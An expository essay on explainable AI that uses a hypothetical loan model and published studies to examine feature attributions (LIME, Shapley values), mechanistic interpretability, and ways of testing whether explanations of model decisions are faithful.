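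### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Someone who asks why the applicant didn't get the loan may want to know what in her application led the model to refuse it, or why people like her tend not to repay, if they do. Boge and Mosig make this distinction for research on explainable AI in general. On a narrow view, the field explains how models work, while on a broader view it also helps to explain what in the world produced the patterns the models have learned.

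Evidence about why a model makes a prediction need not be evidence about why the predicted outcome happens. Suppose a bank finds that its model refuses everyone from a certain postcode. This helps explain the refusals, but it does not show that living there makes anybody less likely to repay. The model may have learned from defaults on loans that a reckless branch manager made there to people who could not afford them. Conversely, a survey showing that people in that postcode often default would not show that the model uses postcodes. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, mention a model that might use a watermark on an X-ray to predict disease. If it does, the watermark explains the prediction but does not cause the disease.

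If a model that relies on postcodes predicts new defaults better than one without them, postcodes probably carry information about repayment. But *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats a mechanism found inside a model only as a source of hypotheses about the world, because the model may compute its answer quite differently from how the world produced the data. Testing such a hypothesis takes new data or experiments outside the model.

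A model can also predict well without explaining much. Boge and Mosig's example is AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence but does not by itself explain why proteins fold as they do.

The bank's letter is about the model, so from here on the fact to be explained is that this model refused this application, whether or not the applicant would have repaid the loan.

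### Three explanations of one refusal

Suppose an analyst at the bank assumes that the model refused the applicant because of only one factor. The model may refuse anyone whose debt is above a limit, anyone whose income is below a limit, or anyone whose postcode is on a list. Any of these rules would have produced the refusal. From his experience of similar models, the analyst gives the debt rule a probability of 0.5, the income rule 0.3 and the postcode rule 0.2.

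The refusal leaves these proportions unchanged, because it was equally probable under all three rules. It could still have supported all three against other rules. If the analyst had first given the three rules probabilities of 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, and the remaining 0.5 to rules that would have approved her, the refusal would have doubled each of the three probabilities, but the odds of debt to postcode would have stayed at 5 to 2.

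To separate the rules, the analyst makes a counterfactual query, which means that he runs the model again on a changed input. He lowers only the debt, and the model still refuses. This counts against the debt rule, but he allows a 5% chance that a query gives the wrong result for the true rule, for example because the debt limit is even lower than he thought. He multiplies each probability by the probability of a refusal under that rule:

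debt: 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025  
income: 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285  
postcode: 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.190

These add up to 0.5. Dividing each by the total gives 0.05 for debt, 0.57 for income and 0.38 for postcode.

He then restores the debt and changes only the postcode. This time the model approves the loan:

debt: 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025  
income: 0.57 × 0.05 = 0.0285  
postcode: 0.38 × 0.95 = 0.3610

The total is 0.392, so the postcode rule now has a probability of about 0.92. The income rule has fallen to 0.07, so the bank's letter, which blamed her income, is probably wrong. The model could easily have refused again, in which case the income rule would have risen to 0.89 and the postcode rule would have fallen to 0.03.

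### When more than one factor matters

These results depend on the assumption that only one factor matters. Suppose the model refuses anyone who has high debt or a listed postcode, and the applicant has both. The model still refuses her when the analyst lowers only her debt or changes only her postcode, because the other factor is enough for a refusal. If he continues to assume a single factor, he will now assign a probability of 0.89 to income, which the model ignores.

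If he then raises only the income, the model refuses a third time, and his probabilities return to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 because each rule has now failed one query and passed two. These unchanged probabilities hide evidence that all three explanations are false, as in van Fraassen's bad lot. If any of the three rules were right, the chance of three refusals in a row would have been only 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 4.5%.

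The analyst could discover the true rule by changing the debt and the postcode together. But he would have to think of trying that pair, and with 20 features that he can keep or change, there are over a million combinations.

A model that refuses only applicants who have *both* a high debt and a listed postcode causes the opposite problem. Changing either one gets the applicant approved. If the analyst lowers the debt, sees the approval and stops there, he will report that the debt was the reason and never learn that the postcode mattered just as much.

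### How LIME and Shapley values work

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to the decision. Two of the most widely used kinds are LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, and Shapley values. Both require running the model many times on changed inputs.

LIME approximates the model near one input with a much simpler model, usually a weighted sum of the features. It has five steps:

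1. Make many copies of the application, with random changes to the features.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the outputs.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
4. Find the weighted sum of the features that best fits the recorded outputs, usually with a penalty that keeps the numbers small or few.
5. Report the number by which the sum multiplies each feature.

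The model that refuses for a high debt or a listed postcode outputs 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. If each of the three features (debt, postcode and income) either keeps the applicant's value or takes a harmless one, there are eight copies of the application. Each change halves a copy's weight in this example. The copies with the high debt all have an output of 1, and those with a low debt have a weighted average output of 2/3. Without the penalty, LIME therefore gives debt the difference, 1/3. It also gives postcode 1/3, and income 0. The number for debt means that a high debt goes with an output about 0.33 higher among copies similar to this application.

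Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee applied them to models in 2017 under the name SHAP. The calculation goes like this:

1. Choose a reference to compare the applicant with, such as someone whom the model approved. SHAP usually averages over many past applicants.
2. Start with the reference's values and switch the features to the applicant's values one at a time.
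3. Record how much each switch changes the output.
4. Do this for every possible order of the features, and average the changes for each feature.

The three features can be put in six orders. Suppose the reference is an approved applicant with a low debt, a good income and an unlisted postcode. In three of the orders, debt comes before postcode and changes the output from 0 to 1. In the other three, the postcode has already changed it, so the debt adds nothing. The Shapley values of debt and postcode are therefore both 1/2, and that of income is 0. With 20 features there would be over two quintillion orders, so software normally estimates the values from a sample.

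A Shapley value of 1/2 for debt means that debt accounts for half of the difference between the applicant's output and the reference's. The value therefore depends on the choice of reference, much as the answer to a "why" question depends on its unstated contrast. If the reference were someone with high debt whom the model also refused, there would be no difference to divide, and every value would be 0.

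Neither number means that the applicant would get the loan if she paid off her debt. This is clearest from a comparison with the model that refuses only applicants who have both problems:

| The model refuses applicants with | Shapley value of debt | LIME number for debt | Result of lowering only the debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| a high debt or a listed postcode | 0.50 | 0.33 | refusal |
| a high debt and a listed postcode | 0.50 | 0.67 | approval |

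The Shapley values are the same for both models, although paying off the debt would help the applicant with only one of them. The LIME numbers differ only because LIME weights the eight copies unequally. With equal weights, it would also give 0.5 in both cases.

### Whether the decision supports an attribution

Shapley values always add up to the model's output minus the reference output. Bilodeau and colleagues call this property completeness:

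sum of the attributions = output for this input − average output for the reference inputs

In the example, 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 1 − 0. This exact match does not confirm the attribution, because the method guarantees it, just as the astronomer's speed was bound to fit the red shift. An attribution of 1 to income and 0 to both debt and postcode would also have the right total, so the total does not support one attribution over another.

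An attribution can still have support from evidence other than the decision it explains. To compute the Shapley values, the analyst needed the model's outputs for eight combinations of features, and only one of these was the refusal he wanted to explain. The other seven are further evidence about the model. The eight outputs show that either a high debt or a listed postcode is enough for a refusal. The analyst loses this information when he averages the outputs into three numbers.

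LIME's weighted sum does not have to match the model's decision exactly. In the example, it gives 1.11 for the applicant, where the true output is 1, and 0.44 for a copy with a low debt and an unlisted postcode, where the true output is 0. Errors this large are useful because they show the analyst that a simple sum describes this model badly. A good fit on copies that LIME had not used to construct the sum would be evidence in its favour.

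It is also debatable whether an attribution is an explanation at all. Boge and Mosig cite several critics who object that the outputs of attribution methods are nothing like the statements philosophers call explanations. The objection is partly right, because "Debt 0.5, postcode 0.5" does not entail a refusal without a generalisation about how the model combines the two, which the attribution leaves out. But someone who has found that generalisation in another way can use the attribution to say which conditions mattered.

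### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation of a model's decision is faithful if it describes what actually produced the decision, and plausible if people find it convincing. Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg argued in 2020 that researchers should distinguish these two properties, and their definitions are now standard. "Your income was too low" is a plausible explanation for a refused loan because people expect banks to care about income. But people had this expectation before they knew anything about the model, so it is weak evidence that the explanation is faithful.

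An implausible explanation may be faithful too. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describe how a program that recognises cars in photographs might rely on the road behind them, which works as long as most of the cars are on roads. An explanation that highlights the road looks wrong, even though it correctly identifies what the program relied on.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, make a similar point about heatmaps, which colour the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most. If the heatmap for a picture of a bird highlights the bird, the model may be sound and the heatmap faithful, or the model may be flawed and the heatmap may fail to show it. If the heatmap highlights the background, either the model or the heatmap may be at fault.

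Suppose that 90% of models are sound and 80% of heatmaps are faithful, and that an unfaithful heatmap always makes a sound model look flawed and a flawed one look sound. If the two kinds of fault are independent, sound models that look flawed make up 18% of cases (0.9 × 0.2), and flawed models that look flawed make up 8% (0.1 × 0.8). Someone who blamed the model whenever the heatmap made it look flawed would be wrong more than two-thirds of the time. These numbers are invented, but the same would be true whenever unfaithful heatmaps are much more common than flawed models.

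A plausible explanation may even do harm. Dembinsky and colleagues cite research by van der Waa and others, who found that people trust a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation carefully.

### Disagreement between attribution methods

If attributions revealed the reasons for a decision, different attribution methods should usually produce similar results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with such methods, and 21 said they had often encountered disagreements between methods. One had seen two explanations that differed on whether a bankruptcy counted for or against refusing a loan.

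Krishna and colleagues then applied six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, to models trained on four datasets. One dataset described criminal defendants by seven features, such as age and number of earlier crimes. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed more on a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features each. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words in the same positions. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images when both used large patches as features.

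In an online study, Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work on machine learning. In 86% of responses, participants either chose by an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

Some of these attributions disagree without contradicting each other. LIME and SHAP gave debt 0.33 and 0.50 in the loan example, and both numbers were correct because they measure different things. Even opposite signs can both be correct if one method compares the applicant with people very like her and the other with the average applicant. Nearly all the data scientists in the interviews recognised that the numbers were not directly comparable. The attributions contradict each other when somebody treats each one as *the* reason for the decision, as a bank might if it had to choose one factor to put in a letter.

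*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more about them. This might work by producing simpler models, which are easier to explain correctly. But if a model has been trained to make two methods agree, their agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, because the training could make them agree even when both are wrong.

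### What an attribution cannot rule out

Bilodeau and colleagues found a more basic problem. Suppose a model scores loan applicants on income alone. The reference applicant earns £20,000 and scores 0.3, while our applicant earns £40,000 and scores 0.5. Completeness requires income's attribution to be 0.2, the difference between the two scores. But the score may still be rising at £40,000, or it may have peaked at £30,000 and be falling. The attribution is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether a higher income would raise or lower her score.

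They proved that this problem affects every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is linear if, whenever the model adds up separate contributions from the features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own contribution. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another common method, meet both conditions. For any attribution of a feature and any behaviour of the model near the input, there is a model that has both, provided that the range of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks, and the reference includes inputs further away.

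A user who sees only the attribution therefore cannot be sure of doing better than chance. Suppose she wants to know whether a model's score rises or falls with income, for incomes near her own. If she tosses a coin, she has a 0.5 chance of being right when the score rises and a 0.5 chance when it falls, and these add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that no way of reading the attribution can guarantee a sum above 1 for every model that might be in use.

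This result covers the worst case, and attributions might work better on the models that people actually train. To find out, they trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They used attributions to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They checked the answers by running the networks on inputs with that feature slightly changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and some other methods that use only nearby inputs did much better on some of the simpler datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

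The results show that people should not use Shapley values to predict what would happen if a feature changed, which is often what an applicant wants to know. Running the model repeatedly with different values of that feature can answer the question directly. The results do not show that Shapley values are wrong about what they measure.

### Explanations of a network's internal mechanism

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability also look inside a network. They try to find a circuit, a part of the network that produces some behaviour, and work out what it computes. This provides much more evidence than the outputs alone, so one might expect it to rule out all but one explanation.

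Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this expectation on networks so small that they could check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a function that is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. A network could compute XOR in different ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A".

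A test of every part of a tiny network that could connect its inputs to its output found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. When each neuron in a circuit was interpreted as a logical step such as "and" or "or", a circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, which makes over 45,000 explanations of the same network.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two ways of computing XOR and looking for groups of neurons that matched the steps. They tested the matches by changing the neurons' values and checking whether the output changed as it should. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each way. The number of explanations generally grew with the size of the network, but it fell when they trained a network to do several tasks at once. They acknowledge that large language models may behave differently from these small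 networks.

Some of these explanations may be compatible. Several circuits could each be enough to compute XOR, just as the debt and the postcode were each enough for a refusal. But Méloux and colleagues held fixed the behaviour to explain and the kind of simplification allowed. Two explanations that claim to describe how the network computes XOR therefore conflict if they give different steps or locate them in different parts of the network. Any of them might be good enough for some purposes, such as predicting what the network will do, but someone who wants to know how the network reached its answer still has to choose between them.

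Some evidence suggests that larger models have a similar problem. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied questions that three small language models had to answer in two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. Yavuz picked 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a question about the first step alone. This usually changed the model's preferred answer, in this case from "Paris" to "France". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons on the questions where replacing all 12 values changed the answer. Two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third. Finding one subset that changes the answer therefore does not show that it is the only one that matters.

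The explanation can also depend on the analyst's choices. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched GPT-2 small, an early language model, for circuits that complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The searches used thousands of combinations of settings from published work. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers of the network. Pairs of combinations led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the circuit in the early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers.

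Part of this variation came from circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored size in the statements, the circuits still differed on the layers 27% of the time. Randomly chosen circuits differed 38% of the time, so the method had found something about the model, but two analysts using different settings could not rely on reaching the same explanation.

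## Testing explanations of model decisions

An explanation of a model's decision usually implies further claims, such as how the model would treat a slightly different applicant. Researchers can check these claims but often have not. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced methods for explaining models. About a third relied entirely on anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that looked reasonable, and only a fifth included a study with users. A few well-chosen examples can show that a method's explanations are plausible, but not that they are faithful to the model.

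### Changing the inputs

The analyst at the bank tested the debt, income and postcode explanations by changing one feature at a time. Researchers run similar tests on pictures. If a heatmap correctly marks the parts of a photograph that led a model to detect a bird, greying out those parts should greatly lower the model's confidence score for "bird". Greying out equally large parts at random should usually lower it less. If both lower it by the same amount, the result counts against the heatmap.

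Covering part of a picture with a grey square can mislead the researcher because the altered picture is unlike anything in the training data. A model that has only processed whole photographs may respond strangely to the square, whatever it covers. Similarly, if an analyst sets a loan applicant's income to zero but leaves her £2,000 monthly mortgage payment unchanged, the model has probably never processed such an application, and its output reveals little about why it refused the original.

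One remedy is to remove the information from the training data and train the model again, so that the altered inputs are no longer unusual. Boge and Mosig describe two particle physics studies that changed the training data. In one, physicists gave a network extra quantities calculated from known laws, and its performance hardly improved. In the other, they removed the information about such quantities, and performance collapsed. The networks had apparently been computing these quantities from the original data. But a retrained model is a different model, so its failure shows that the task requires the information and is only indirect evidence that the original model used it.

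Researchers can also test an explanation of a whole model by removing a feature. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, give figures for PREDICT, a model that estimates a patient's five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Removing age reduces the model's R², a measure of how much of the variation in outcomes it accounts for, from 0.30 to 0.08. Age alone ranks patients by risk almost as well as the full model, scoring 0.69 against 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These figures support the claim that PREDICT relies heavily on age. However, if the model had also used year of birth, removing age would have made almost no difference, because year of birth contains the same information. A feature can therefore seem unimportant in this test only because another feature can replace it.

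### Randomising the weights

A neural network's weights are numbers that multiply the signals passing between its parts, and they contain what the network has learned. If a researcher replaces the weights of a network trained to recognise birds with random numbers, it can no longer do so, and an explanation of how it recognised a bird should change too.

Julius Adebayo and colleagues turned this idea into a test for saliency maps, a kind of heatmap, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They illustrated the idea with a model that computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. Increasing *x*₁ by one unit changes the output by *w*₁, and increasing *x*₂ by one unit changes it by *w*₂. An explanation based on sensitivity is therefore just the pair of weights, so it must change when the weights change.

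In real networks, they randomised all the weights, either at once or layer by layer, and also randomised single layers while leaving the others unchanged. They then compared the new map with the original using measures such as rank correlation, which is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. They also compared the original map with one from a network trained on shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), they found that the maps from some methods, including Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the weights or the training data.

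Such maps can still look convincing. As Nauta and colleagues recount, Adebayo's group showed that saliency maps can closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that draws the outlines in a picture without using the network. Someone who expects the network to have relied on the bird sees its outline in the map and takes that for an explanation.

However, failing the test does not always mean the method is flawed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the pictures used. One possible reason is that if a picture contains a single object on a plain background, even a random network has little else to respond to. When the researchers designed new tasks to control for the effect of the pictures, Guided Backpropagation passed.

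Passing the test does not establish that a map is accurate. A program that coloured pixels at random would pass, because it would produce a new map every time, and so would a method that reversed the true order of importance. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a network designed to produce its own saliency maps, and reports that the maps changed a great deal when the researchers randomised the weights. The paper concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but the result shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

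### Random networks as a baseline

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to match the people's emotions. The analysis tested many places separately without correcting for the number of tests. If each of 1,000 places has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there will be about 50 false alarms.

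*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns of a similar problem with neural networks, since many methods find explanations even in a network with random weights. The proposed remedy is to apply the same method to many randomised copies of the network and compare how well the explanations fit:

p = (1 + number of random networks with at least as good a fit) / (1 + number of random networks)

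If none of 100 random networks does as well as the trained one, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If ten do, p is 11/101, or about 0.11, which researchers would not normally count as significant. The random networks help estimate how good the fit would have been if the explanation were false.

One experiment used BERT, an early language model, and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. For each layer, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that used the network's internal activity to predict whether a sentence was positive or negative. They tested each probe on sentences it had not been trained on. Probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer of 100 randomised networks. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show that BERT works out the sentiment. A random network still turns different words into different numbers, so a probe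 can probably learn which numbers go with "awful".

In a second experiment, the probes had to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. The middle layers of the trained network did beat the random ones significantly, but by much less than they beat guessing. The other layers may well contain the same information, but the probes' ability to read it from them is no evidence that BERT learned to compute it there.

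An explanation passes only a weak test if it fits the trained model better than it fits a completely random network. An explanation of how a model decides to refuse loans might pass just because the trained model handles numbers sensibly, whatever its reasons for refusing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore also suggests more demanding comparisons, such as randomising only one block of the network or using a copy from partway through its training.

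### Models with a known reason

Checking an explanation is simple when the right answer is already known, so researchers sometimes build models for which they know it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* compares three networks on pictures that each contain a shape and a digit. One network was trained to identify the shape, another was trained to identify the digit, and the third had random weights. A good saliency map should highlight the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

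This test is informative because it uses both networks on the same picture. An edge detector would outline both objects each time, and a method that always preferred the digit would be wrong about the shape network. A method that chose one object at random would be right about half the time. The saliency methods in the experiment highlighted the correct object, and their maps looked different from those for the random network. In a similar test with photographs, two methods correctly highlighted only the espresso.

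Comparing the two loan models with the same Shapley values also required knowing their rules. An analyst studying a real bank's model could not have told from the values what they left out.

The researchers know which object determines the correct label, but this does not guarantee that the network uses it. If the triangles in the training pictures are slightly brighter than the squares, a network can learn to identify shapes by their brightness. Even without such a shortcut, the network may reach the answer in an unexpected way. For example, knowing what the tiny XOR networks computed did not show how they computed it. To be certain of the mechanism, a researcher has to set the weights by hand, which is practical only for very small models. A method that explains those correctly may not work on larger ones.

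### Predicting the model from an explanation

An explanation that shows how a model works should help people predict the model's decisions on new inputs. Researchers call this simulatability. In a typical experiment, one group of people sees the explanation and another does not, and both groups predict the model's decisions. The explanation fails the test if the first group predicts no better than the second.

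A false explanation can pass this test by helping people predict a model's decisions. Suppose a bank's model refuses everyone from certain postcodes and approves everyone else, ignoring income. Of 100 new applicants, 20 live in those postcodes, and 16 of those have low incomes. Another 4 people with low incomes live elsewhere. Someone who knows only that most applicants get loans will predict 100 approvals and get 80 right. Someone who has been told that the model refuses people with low incomes will predict 20 refusals and 80 approvals. She will get 16 of the refusals and 76 of the approvals right, so the false explanation gives her 92 correct predictions instead of 80.

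Researchers cited by Nauta and colleagues think that studies with people also favour simple explanations that match what people already expect over more faithful ones. Such studies are also slow. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues replaced the human reader with GPT-4, a language model. GPT-4 wrote descriptions of what activates each of about 300,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. It then used each description to predict the neuron's activity on ten passages, five that activated it strongly and five chosen at random. Each description's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

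Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested these descriptions more thoroughly. They took 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%, and collected sentences containing words that fit each description, as well as text that activated each neuron. Only 64% of the words that fit a description activated the neuron, and only half of the text that activated a neuron fit its description. For example, a neuron described as responding to days of the week responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

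The original scores missed these errors because of how Bills and colleagues chose the passages. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake will show up only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand contains it, the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The description will almost always get an excellent score, though half of what it covers is wrong. Huang and colleagues would have tested both years.

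As a baseline, they also paired descriptions with random neurons. These descriptions did not predict single neurons at all. But a classifier trained to combine 16 neurons scored 0.69 with random neurons and 0.73 with neurons whose descriptions matched, where 1 is perfect. Most of the 0.73 therefore came from the classifier and the number of neurons, not from the descriptions.

Later work often describes combinations of neurons instead, using sparse autoencoders to look for patterns of activity with a recognisable meaning. These descriptions also need a baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders found apparently meaningful patterns in networks with random weights.

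### Intervening on a network's parts

A neuron may be active whenever a year appears in the text without affecting what the model does with the year. To find out whether the model uses the neuron, a researcher has to change the neuron's activity and see whether the model's behavior changes.

Huang and colleagues did this by swapping activity between inputs. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should answer 2024, and given "The year after 2000 is", it should answer 2001. If the model uses certain neurons to represent the year, replacing their activity on the first sentence with their activity on the second should make it answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, that is evidence against the claim about those neurons.

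The tests covered numbers, verbs, places and expressions of time, which together accounted for about 80,000 of the descriptions. For each concept, Huang and colleagues swapped the neurons whose descriptions had scored best and recorded how often the answer changed as expected. On most tasks, this worked no better than swapping the same number of random neurons. Choosing neurons whose activity correlated with the relevant words worked far better. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlations accounted for about 80% of the effect. The model did use neurons for these concepts, but the descriptions were a poor guide to which ones. Swapping a single neuron was not enough to change an answer in any of the tasks.

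A test like this can wrongly reject an explanation if another part of the network takes over when a researcher disables the part being tested. Researchers call this compensation the hydra effect. The same mistake can happen with the loan model that refuses applicants for a high debt or a listed postcode, because an applicant with both would still be refused if only the debt were removed.

Changing a network's activity to test an explanation can wrongly support that explanation. The change may activate a part of the network that plays no role in normal use. The researcher also has to decide which activity corresponds to which step of the explanation, and a flexible enough matching method can almost always find a fit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites 2025 work by Sutter and colleagues in which methods of this kind found explanations even in random networks. Incompatible explanations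 can therefore score equally well.

Intervention is also needed to test explanations of newer models that do some of their reasoning in internal activity instead of words. Researchers have proposed explanations of how these "latent thoughts" lead to the models' answers, but the paper cites studies, including Aswal and colleagues (2026), that found the thoughts often do not cause the answers.

### A testable criterion for explainable models

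People often call a whole model "inherently explainable", usually because it is a regression or a decision tree and so seems easy to understand. Merry and colleagues wanted to replace this intuition with something a regulator could check.

On one definition, a claim about a model is verifiable if there is a method for determining whether it accurately describes the model's behaviour, and the intended audience accepts that method as adequate. The method may be a mathematical derivation, a logical inference, a computer check or an experiment. This definition concerns the standard a method must meet more than who can use it, so a claim about a loan decision can be verifiable even if the applicant cannot check it herself.

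An explanation of part of a model has two components, a hypothesis about what the part does and evidence that it does so. The audience need not understand both equally well. Merry and colleagues compare the audience to a patient, who can understand that beta-blockers reduce stage fright by slowing the heart without being able to read the clinical trials. They agree with critics who say that a feature attribution is not an explanation by itself, but they allow that it may be evidence for a hypothesis.

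A model is inherently explainable if somebody can do the following:

1. Divide the model into parts that together include all of it.
2. Give a hypothesis and valid evidence for each part.
3. Do the same for every way in which the parts combine, until one hypothesis covers the whole model from its inputs to its output.

The third step explains why a regression with five features is easy to understand but one with 10,000 usually is not. The statement "all 10,000 features add up" is true but does not help anyone understand the model. Merry and colleagues also argue that most densely connected neural networks fail at the first step. Even a network with 37 nodes can have 336 connections, and there are more than 10¹⁰¹ ways to choose a set of them. Researchers need not try every set, so this number does not rule out finding meaningful parts. Meeting the criterion is also sufficient but not necessary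 for a model to be explainable, so a model that fails it may still be explainable.

Their worked case is PREDICT, which about a third of primary care practices in New Zealand use. It was developed from the records of 401,752 patients and has 12 features. They wrote one hypothesis for each feature, four for groups of features, and one for the whole model. The hypothesis about age is that each additional year increases the risk by about 7–8%. The model adds up a contribution from each feature and raises *e* to the power of the total. For women, one more year adds 0.0756 to the total, so the risk at any moment, called the hazard, is multiplied by:

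*e*^0.0756 ≈ 1.078

The figure for men is 1.070, so the hypothesis is correct. Because it follows from the model's formula, data from more patients could not prove it wrong about the model.

However, the same arithmetic shows that other hypotheses in the paper are wrong, if the numbers printed as evidence are right. One is that former smokers have a 15–25% higher risk than people who have never smoked, but the evidence gives a hazard only 9% higher for women and 8% higher for men. Another is that diabetes roughly doubles the hazard at the age of 40. For women, whose average age in the data was 56.1, the formula gives:

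0.544 − 0.0223 × (40 − 56.1) ≈ 0.903  
*e*^0.903 ≈ 2.47

The hazard is therefore about two and a half times as high. Merry and colleagues drafted the explanation with generative AI tools and checked it by hand. By their own criterion, the explanation is not yet valid, though its errors are easy to correct. The errors are also good evidence that the criterion is useful, since a reader with a calculator can find them.

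The evidence in these cases concerns only the model. PREDICT assigns women who take drugs for high blood pressure a 40% higher hazard than other women with the same other features and average blood pressure. Part of the hypothesis is that the hazard is higher because doctors prescribe the drugs to people who are already at risk. That is very plausible, but the 40% would be the same if the drugs themselves were harmful.

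### Testing a heatmap in the laboratory

To test an explanation that goes beyond the model, researchers need new observations of the world. In 2022, Schuhmacher and colleagues proposed a way to do this in medical imaging, which Boge and Mosig describe in detail. Developers usually check only whether a model's output matches the label that somebody has given the image. Schuhmacher and colleagues add further steps:

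1. The model classifies an image of a tissue sample, and an explanation method produces a heatmap.
2. Someone with medical knowledge uses the heatmap to form a hypothesis, for example that the highlighted regions are tumour.
3. She works out what another experiment on the sample should show if the hypothesis is true.
4. A laboratory carries out the experiment, which may refute the hypothesis.

The hypothesis is about the tissue, and looking at the image again would do little to test it because the image contains no direct evidence of the mutations or gene activity that distinguish a tumour. Some of these images also record too many wavelengths for people to interpret by eye.

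Schuhmacher and colleagues trained a network to distinguish images with tumours from images without. Heatmaps highlighted connected regions, which suggested that the network had learned to locate tumours, but it might have been responding to something else, such as bright pixels. To test this hypothesis, they compared the heatmaps with tissue stained with haematoxylin and eosin, dyes that make cells visible under a microscope. The tumours in the stained tissue matched the highlighted regions. If they had been elsewhere, the hypothesis would have been wrong.

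This was an independent test, since nobody had used the staining to produce the heatmaps. How well it rules out the bright-pixel explanation depends on the samples. If tumours were usually brighter than healthy tissue, both explanations would predict roughly the same match. Samples with bright healthy tissue would distinguish the two much better. A laboratory could also cut out the highlighted regions and measure their gene activity, but this too would show only what the regions contain, not which of their properties the network uses.

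Boge and Mosig point out that this study explains the network's output, not how tumours develop. They take an example of an explanation that goes further from pharmacology. In 2021, Feldmann and colleagues trained models to predict whether a compound acts on two particular proteins or only one. They used Shapley values to find the parts of each molecule that mattered most to the prediction, and in several compounds these parts formed the structure of caffeine. This suggested that caffeine is responsible for the double action. They then searched the literature and found a 2008 study of a different group of compounds that contained caffeine and acted on two proteins.

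Boge and Mosig conclude that the only reasonable remaining explanation is that the double action is connected to caffeine. The 2008 study supports this, but the conclusion is too strong. A few compounds in the data contained caffeine and acted on only one protein, and the models wrongly classified almost all of them as acting on two. These errors are good evidence that the models relied on caffeine, but the compounds also show that caffeine is not enough to produce the double action. A better test, which Boge and Mosig suggest, would compare many different compounds that contain caffeine with a control group that does not.

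### Predictive success and the true mechanism

A critic may still object that a successful test shows only that an explanation predicts well, not that it describes the true mechanism. The reader who believed that the bank's model refuses people with low incomes was right about 92 of 100 applicants, even though the model ignored income. Tests inside a network have the same weakness, as the many perfect matches in the XOR networks show.

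*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* traces the problem to two sources. Several explanations may fit the same observations, for example when low incomes and listed postcodes usually occur together. Or the network may contain several mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the behaviour. More observations of the same kind don't help in either case.

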